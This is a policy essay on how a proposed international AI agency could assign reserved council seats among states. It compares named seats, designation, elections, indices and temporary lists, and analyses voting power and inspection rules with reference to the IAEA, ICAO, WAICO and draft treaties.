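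It is harder to say which government has power over a particular company. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from raw materials to data, and recorded which countries take part in each. They counted each country's elements twice, first by where suppliers have their headquarters and then by where the work happens. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one of them is produced or operated in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while four are produced or operated in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither the location of a headquarters nor the location of the work proves government control.

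DeepMind, a developer close to the frontier of AI, could count towards either Britain or the United States. Its head office is in London, but Google owns it, and Stanford HAI lists its research under Google in its tally of organisations. A criterion based on the parent company's headquarters would credit its models to the United States, while one based on where researchers work would help Britain. Liberia's foreign-owned fleet raised the same difficulty in shipping, but the wording of that treaty supported using registration, whereas "most advanced in AI" does not indicate which test to use.

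Data centres separate ownership from location even more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent it from abroad. Suppose an American company builds a data centre in Malaysia and a Chinese developer trains a model there. Malaysia could claim the compute by territory, the United States by ownership and China by use, and a treaty that allowed all three claims would count the same chips three times.

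The host state may not know enough about the chips on its territory to make its claim. In December 2026 a Malaysian minister said that the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers in the country, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Trade records have not supplied the missing information. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion.

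Territory is still probably the best basis for assigning compute to states. A government can inspect a building on its soil or cut off its electricity, whoever owns the chips. The drawback is that a country with cheap power and few AI researchers, as Norway might be, could win a seat by hosting data centers that others own.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

Public rankings mostly cover public models, so they leave out stronger systems that companies are still testing or have decided not to release. The real American lead is wider than the rankings suggest if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, and narrower if they hold back less.

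Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much compute went into a model, but developers have been disclosing less. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size or training time of several of their largest models. Developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without their training code.

A deciding body could ask governments to declare unreleased models in confidence, but a state that wanted a seat would have a reason to exaggerate, and it could not easily prove its claim without showing the model to rivals. If a declaration also brought inspections, the state might prefer to say nothing. An AI agency would probably base both seats and inspections on the same capability, so governments near the cut-off would have to weigh one against the other.

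A criterion that counts dangerous systems would also reward a state for building them. IAEA members rejected a similar proposal from Pakistan to limit permanent seats to the states with nuclear weapons.

### Taiwan

Taiwan would have one of the strongest claims to a seat if it were a UN member. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly on the island, and Taiwan ranks second in AI-related exports. But Taiwan has not been represented in the UN since 1971, and Beijing claims it as part of China.

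An agency open only to UN members would have to decide how to count Taiwan's chip production. Counting it as China's would credit Beijing with factories that it does not control and that stopped making advanced chips for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, under American export rules. Leaving it out would remove the most important producer from any ranking of chip production. International trade data already have a similar problem. The dataset that World Trade Atlas uses has no entry for Taiwan and places its exports under "Other Asia, nes" ("not elsewhere specified").

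The World Trade Organization set a precedent for separate membership when it admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a customs territory, a status that does not require statehood. China, which had joined a few weeks earlier, accepted the arrangement. It would be much less likely to accept Taiwan on the council of an agency that dealt with security.

If the treaty counted production by territory, part of the problem would shrink over time. TSMC is investing in several factories in Arizona and in Japan and Germany, so some of its capacity would count for the host countries. The ranking would be easier to apply, but the agency would still have no direct relationship with the authorities who govern TSMC's main plants.

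### The European Union as one member

The EU regulates the most capable AI models through a single law, the AI Act, so it has a better claim to act for its members on AI than in most fields. It is also far stronger than any one member. The eight EU countries in Stanford HAI's list together have about 120,000 AI authors and inventors, more than twice India's total. Five EU countries together have 1,461 data centres, more than any single state except the United States. The bloc is weak in models, with only one, from France.

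If a single EU entry replaces its members, the EU comes third in the equal-weight ranking. Germany and France lose their separate seats, and South Korea and India both get in instead of competing for one place. Many other governments would like these changes.

Germany and France would have the most to lose if an EU seat replaced those of its members. Both hold reserved seats at the IAEA, ICAO and the ILO, and neither has given one up for the EU. They might accept an EU seat in addition to their own, but then the same researchers and data centres would count twice, and other groups of states could ask for the same treatment. A treaty that admits the EU would need a rule that EU members' capability counts either for them or for the bloc. The same choice arises in the reform plan that would let the EU qualify jointly for a Security Council seat.

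## Which design would suit an international AI agency?

An agency that needed both the United States and China could give them named seats for a fixed period and let its members fill the other reserved seats through contested elections among capable states. None of the main proposals from 2025 and 2026 includes this arrangement. Most do not mention seats, and the most detailed draft gives control to the United States and China without setting a date for sharing it with other states.

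### What the proposals say about seats

In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would support a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he compared the body to the IAEA. He suggested building it by linking national AI safety institutes, the government offices that test advanced models. He did not say which states would sit on its governing body, who would choose them or how they would vote.

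An agency modeled on the IAEA would not put the United States in charge, because each member of the IAEA's Board has one vote. To lead formally, the United States would need a power that the IAEA's founders did not grant, such as a veto, a heavier vote or the right to appoint the agency's head.

OpenAI's later statements moved away from the May suggestion. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum of governments and technical experts, again with the IAEA as one of his models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Two weeks later Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called for a global approach built on "democratic values", which is hard to reconcile with a seat for China. By September OpenAI was asking only for technical standards that each government could adopt or ignore, and seats would matter much less in a body that cannot bind anyone.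 *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists ten countries, not including China, whose safety institutes OpenAI wanted to build on.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a design further from the treaty model. It would be a US-led standards body like Wall Street's private, industry-funded watchdog, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

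*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the most detailed draft. It aims to stop anyone from building AI that is much better than people at every kind of thinking. An Executive Council would run the agreement, and the draft names the United States and China as its first two members. The Council could take new decisions only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical staff's decisions. It would appoint the Director-General, approve challenge inspections (inspections of suspected violations) and adopt a budget funded by its members. Other states could join the Council later, but the draft sets no criterion for admitting them and leaves their admission to negotiation.

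This draft would give the United States and China great power over other countries' AI industries. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the basic calculations used in training, and requires permission for runs above 10²². If a French company wanted to train a model between those limits, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve it in writing. France would have no vote on the Council, though the Council could invite it to speak. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to consent. They model the Council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the resemblance is slight because the Board is far larger and has no vetoes.

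China has already founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that it has only two organs, a secretariat and a Council in which every member sits. It has no smaller governing body, so there are no seats to reserve. The Council decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members. Each of them, including China, has one vote, so if all voted, 25 votes would carry a decision and 13 would block it.

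China has influence in WAICO regardless of its vote, because it proposed the organisation and hosts the headquarters in Shanghai, and because most of the other members have little technical capability. SESEC leaves open whether those members will adopt Chinese-led standards. Of the twelve states that would win a seat under at least one of the four Stanford HAI indicators in the previous section, only China has joined WAICO. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so a small steering group could emerge later.

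The United Nations has a forum on AI governance but no AI agency. All 193 members could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it and that its mandate covers only one more session, in May 2027. A separate panel of 40 experts assesses the evidence, and its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations. The panel's membership was also contentious, and the United States asked for a recorded vote on it, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

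In November the Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) does not specify who would run it. At WAICO's launch he had said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A forum of 193 states can meet that standard, unlike a council of twenty.

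Earlier work did not address seats either. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals, lists even the choice between consensus and majority voting as an open question.

### Five clauses for the same council

Suppose an AI agency has a Conference of all its members and a Council with twenty seats. Members elect fourteen of the seats by region, and the treaty reserves the other six for leading AI states. The founders could write the clause for those six seats in at least five ways.

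They could name the holders. The six here are those that ranked highest under the industry weights in the previous section:

> Canada, China, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States of America shall be members of the Council.

They could copy the IAEA and let the outgoing Council choose:

> Each June, the Council shall designate as members for the following year the six states most advanced in artificial intelligence.

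They could use a measure to decide who may stand, and an election to decide who wins:

> Every three years, the Conference shall elect six members of the Council by secret ballot from the twelve states with the most AI computing capacity on their territory. Each of the twelve shall be a candidate unless it declines in writing.

The second sentence of this clause responds to ICAO's experience, where there have never been more candidates than importance seats since 1974. It removes the need for states to volunteer for a seat, which could offend the current holder.

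They could leave the choice to a published index:

> On 1 March of every second year, the Secretariat shall publish the index in Annex A. The six states with the highest scores shall take the reserved seats on 1 July. A state may appeal within thirty days to three independent statisticians, whose ruling shall bind the Council.

Annex A would contain the indicators and their weights, so the founders would have to agree on both before the agency opened. Appeals would cover data and arithmetic. At the ILO, by contrast, appeals go to the plenary, where governments can vote for whichever state they prefer.

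Finally, they could begin with a list and replace it later:

> The states in Annex B shall be members of the Council for six years. The six states with the highest scores on the index in Annex A shall then replace them. If Annex A is not in force by the end of the six years, the Conference shall elect six Council members from among all members of the Agency.

The last sentence of the clause matters most because it would make listed states that delayed the index face an open election. The UN Charter also provided for a review after ten years, but the review needed a further decision, and the permanent members lost nothing by waiting.

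### Fourteen votes to act, seven to block

If all twenty members of the Council vote, a decision needs 14 votes to reach two-thirds, and seven votes can block it. The six reserved members therefore need one elected member to join them to block a decision. The 14 elected members can pass a decision without the six, but only if they all agree.

Abstentions help the six if the rule counts only votes cast. When three elected members abstain, 17 votes remain, 12 of them must be in favour, and the six can block a decision by themselves. The founders could instead require two-thirds of the whole Council, which is always 14 votes. An abstention would then have the same effect as a vote against, so the six could block a proposal by persuading just one elected member to abstain.

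A veto would remove the need for allies. The table uses the Shapley–Shubik index, the voting power measure used in the discussion of the Security Council.

| Rule | Who can block a decision | Index of each reserved member | Index of each elected member |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | Any seven members | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Veto for all six reserved members | Any one of the six, or any seven members | 0.159 | 0.0032 |
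| Veto for the United States and China only | Either of the two, or any seven members | 0.295 for those two, 0.023 for the other four | 0.023 |

The method is the same as for the Security Council, so with six vetoes an elected member's index is:

1/20 × 1,716/27,132 ≈ 0.0032

An elected member would then have about a fiftieth of a reserved member's power. Limiting the veto to the United States and China would make each elected member seven times as powerful, but Britain, Canada, France and Germany would have no more power than an elected member.

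The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when the Council fails to decide. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General can tighten the limit on training at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either member with a veto could therefore restore the looser limit by blocking approval. If the change instead stayed in force until the Council cancelled it, either could keep the tighter limit by blocking the cancellation.

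Founders who wanted something between a plain vote and a veto could borrow the Seabed Authority's chamber rule. Under that rule, a decision would fail if a majority of the reserved members opposed it, so four of the six could block it together, but no state could do so alone.

### How the clauses handle five problems

The table gives the likely result when each clause meets the same five situations, assuming that no member has a veto.

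| Clause | A leading state demands a guarantee | A newcomer overtakes a holder | A holder faces an accusation | Capability is secret | The treaty caps training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named seats | It gets one | No change without an amendment | It keeps its seat | No effect | No effect |
| Designation by the Council | Very likely seat, no guarantee | The Council probably adds a seat | The Council may drop it | Members can rely on private intelligence | Members can use other grounds |
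| Election within a class | It could lose the ballot | The newcomer can win the next election | Voters may drop it | Only known chips count | Candidates stay the same, winners can change |
| Published index | Seat only while it ranks in the top six | The newcomer enters at the next review | It keeps its seat | Only published data count | The ranking may freeze |
| Temporary list | Guarantee for six years | The newcomer waits up to six years | It keeps its seat | No effect until the index applies | The index may confirm the list |

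### A leading state demands a guarantee

The United States is the state most likely to make this demand, and it would worry most about election within a class. It would certainly be among the twelve candidates, but more than half of the Conference could still vote against it, as Russia found at ICAO. The IAEA's method is safer in practice, though the six would need votes from five elected members to renew their seats by simple majority. Under an index, the United States would keep its seat unless it fell from first to seventh.

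A powerful state may want something other than a guaranteed seat. The United States has had a guaranteed place on the Seabed Authority's Council since 1994 but has never ratified the convention. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* links the failure to ratify to the absence of weighted voting. It contrasts this with Intelsat, the satellite consortium, where the United States could have built a system alone but accepted less control in return for the goodwill an international system brought. The United States is in a similar position with AI, which it can develop without an agency's help.

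Founders could therefore offer heavier votes instead. ITER, the international fusion project, gives the EU about 45 per cent of the votes and no other member more than about 10 per cent.

### A newcomer overtakes a holder

Suppose South Korea overtakes France in AI. With named seats, France would keep its seat and South Korea would have to win a regional one. If the outgoing Council chose who held the reserved seats, the histories of the IAEA and ICAO suggest that it would recommend adding a seventh to avoid offending France.

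Adding seats can unintentionally change the balance of votes. With seven reserved seats in a Council of 21, 14 votes carry a decision and eight block it, so the reserved members still need one ally to block. If the Council adds one more reserved seat, perhaps for India, it has eight reserved seats out of 22. A decision then needs 15 votes, so the eight reserved members can block it by themselves, a joint veto that nobody wrote into the treaty. The founders could prevent this by requiring at least two new elected seats for every new reserved one.

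An election within a class would give South Korea a chance at a seat within three years. It would be on the ballot automatically, and voters could drop France without any country having to run against it.

The index would respond the fastest to change, perhaps too fast for states near the cut-off. The treaty could require a challenger to beat the sixth state's score by a margin, say 10 per cent, or to finish ahead of it at two reviews in a row. Either rule would also slow real changes. With reviews every two years, the second rule would delay a newcomer by two years, and AI companies can release several generations of models in that time.

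### A member judged in its own case

None of the five clauses deals properly with a seat holder that may have broken the treaty. Named seats and an index protect the holder whatever it has done. Designation and election let other members remove it, but for any reason and only when its term ends. The treaty needs a separate rule for holders accused of breaking it, whichever way it fills the seats.

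Several older treaties restrict members from voting on their own disputes. Under the Chicago Convention, a member of ICAO's Council may not vote on a dispute to which it is a party. The League's court applied the same principle in 1925, when Britain and Turkey disagreed over the border of Iraq. It advised that the League Council had to be unanimous but that the two parties' votes did not count, even though Britain was a permanent member. The UN Charter's rule is weaker because it requires parties to a dispute to abstain only in some votes on peaceful settlement.

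The default outcome can matter more than who votes. The test-ban treaty requires at least 30 of its 51 council members to approve an on-site inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the whole Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may take part in the decision.

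The next table applies these rules to the council of twenty. In this example, the accused state holds a reserved seat, the other five reserved members want to protect it, and every eligible member votes.

| Rule | Votes needed | Elected allies needed to prevent an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds to approve, with a veto for the accused | 14 of 20 | 0 |
| Two-thirds to approve, accused may vote | 14 of 20 | 1 |
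| Two-thirds to approve, accused may not vote | 13 of 19 | 2 |
| Test-ban proportion to approve, accused may vote | 12 of 20 | 3 |
| Three-quarters of the whole Council to stop it, accused may not vote | 15 of 20 | 10 |

Excluding the accused state raises the number of allies it needs to block an inspection from one to two, while making inspections the default raises it to ten. Founders who care about enforcement should therefore argue about the default first.

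A bloc could also abuse exclusion by accusing a rival shortly before a close vote to keep it from voting. The treaty could guard against this by excluding a state only from votes about its own alleged breach, and only after the technical staff have found a case to answer. The Council could then suspend the state's vote but let it keep attending, so that the others could still negotiate with it.

These rules cannot work in a council of two, because excluding the accused would leave its accuser as the only judge. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections and acts only by consensus, and the article that creates it does not require an accused member to stand aside. Read on its own, that article would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own data centres. The draft relies instead on each country's own intelligence gathering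 and, as a last resort, on members acting directly against a violator. Adding a third member would not solve the problem if decisions still required everyone's consent.

### Capability is secret

Named seats have an advantage because no government can win one by exaggerating what its laboratories can do. An index cannot include undisclosed information. If the Council designates the seat holders instead, its members can act on intelligence that they would never publish, but states without large intelligence services would have to trust those that have them.

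The best remedy is to count only what inspectors can check. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each member to register every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would have 120 days to register them and would update the register at least every 90 days. The register is meant to expose secret training, but an agency could also use its figures to decide who qualifies for a seat. A state would then get no credit for hidden chips, so one that wanted a seat would have a reason to declare them.

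However, the register would not reveal an unreleased model, and two states with equal numbers of chips can have software of very different quality. Relying on the register might also deny a Council seat to the state that was hiding the most, which could be the one the others most needed to talk to.

### The treaty caps training

A limit on training would make some measures of capability useless for assigning seats. If the treaty ranked states by their largest training run and banned runs above 10²⁴ operations, every leading state could reach the limit and they would all tie. If it counted only runs from before the ban, the criterion would produce a fixed list, much like the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state. A state such as India could not earn a seat by training a larger model, because doing so would breach the treaty.

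States at the same legal limit could still differ enormously in how quickly they could break out of the agreement. Scher and colleagues count an H100 as 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A state that ran 1,000 of them at half that speed would complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in:

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5) ≈ 2 million seconds, or about 23 days

With 100,000 chips it would take less than six hours. Computing capacity would therefore still distinguish the states that matter most to the agreement, even if none of them ever trained a larger model.

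The number of operations also becomes an unreliable measure of capability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developers need only a third as many operations each year as the year before to reach the same capability. If that continued for three years, a run at the limit would match what a run 27 times larger could achieve at the start. Their draft also restricts research to prevent this. If the restrictions failed, capability would keep rising while every state's score stayed the same.

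If an index replaces the temporary list after six years of restricted training under a cap, the index might only confirm the founders in their seats. The founders should therefore base it on something that can still change, such as registered computing capacity or contributions to inspections. An index of contributions would give states without a large AI industry a way onto the Council, but it would no longer measure which states are most advanced.

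### Names, criteria or neither

The best reason to name states in an AI treaty is speed. Governments already know that the United States and China lead. If they first had to agree on an index for ranking states, they might spend years negotiating its weights while companies built the systems that the agency was supposed to control. But the need for speed justifies naming only those two states, and only at the start. A different set of weights would change which states came fifth and sixth, so naming six states in the treaty would make an arbitrary choice permanent.

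Criteria are most useful for those lower places. A government that expects its AI industry to grow has a reason to support an agency that will make room for it, and less reason to help build a rival. But such promises have seldom come true. Criterion-based seats at the IAEA and ICAO have hardly changed hands since the 1970s. Fixed review dates and automatic candidacy are meant to make seats change hands more often, but no major agency has tried the two together. They also cannot stop governments from privately agreeing to vote for the current holders.

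The argument for having no reserved seats is stronger for AI than it was for aviation. The most capable states would also have the most to lose from inspections, and reserving six seats for them would leave them one vote short of blocking any decision against them. Hall, in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, argues for an international agency because AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states. Capable states also tend to win open elections, so most of them would probably be on the Council anyway.

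However, an elected Council could adopt rules that no government with a major AI company had voted for, and those same governments would have to enforce them. WAICO gives every member an equal vote, and only one of the leading AI states has joined. This is weak evidence that equal voting deters such states, because the United States and its allies had other reasons to stay out of an organisation that China founded.

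The founders do not have to treat all six seats alike. They could write:

> For nine years, China and the United States of America shall be members of the Council. Every three years, the Conference shall elect four members from the ten other states with the most registered AI computing capacity. After nine years, the Conference shall elect all six members from the twelve states with the most such capacity.

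This clause guarantees seats to the two states the agency could do little without, and opens the other four seats to competition from the start. Registered capacity would remain a meaningful criterion under a cap on training, and states would get no credit for chips they hide. The treaty would still need the rule that inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the Council objects.

This design is weakest in the ninth year, when the United States or China could threaten to leave unless the others extended its guarantee. Both countries might also refuse to join without a veto. If the other founders had to concede something, they could agree that a decision fails when the United States and China both vote against it. Together, the two could then stop the Council from imposing a rule that neither would enforce, but neither could block an inspection of its own data centres without its main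 rival's vote.
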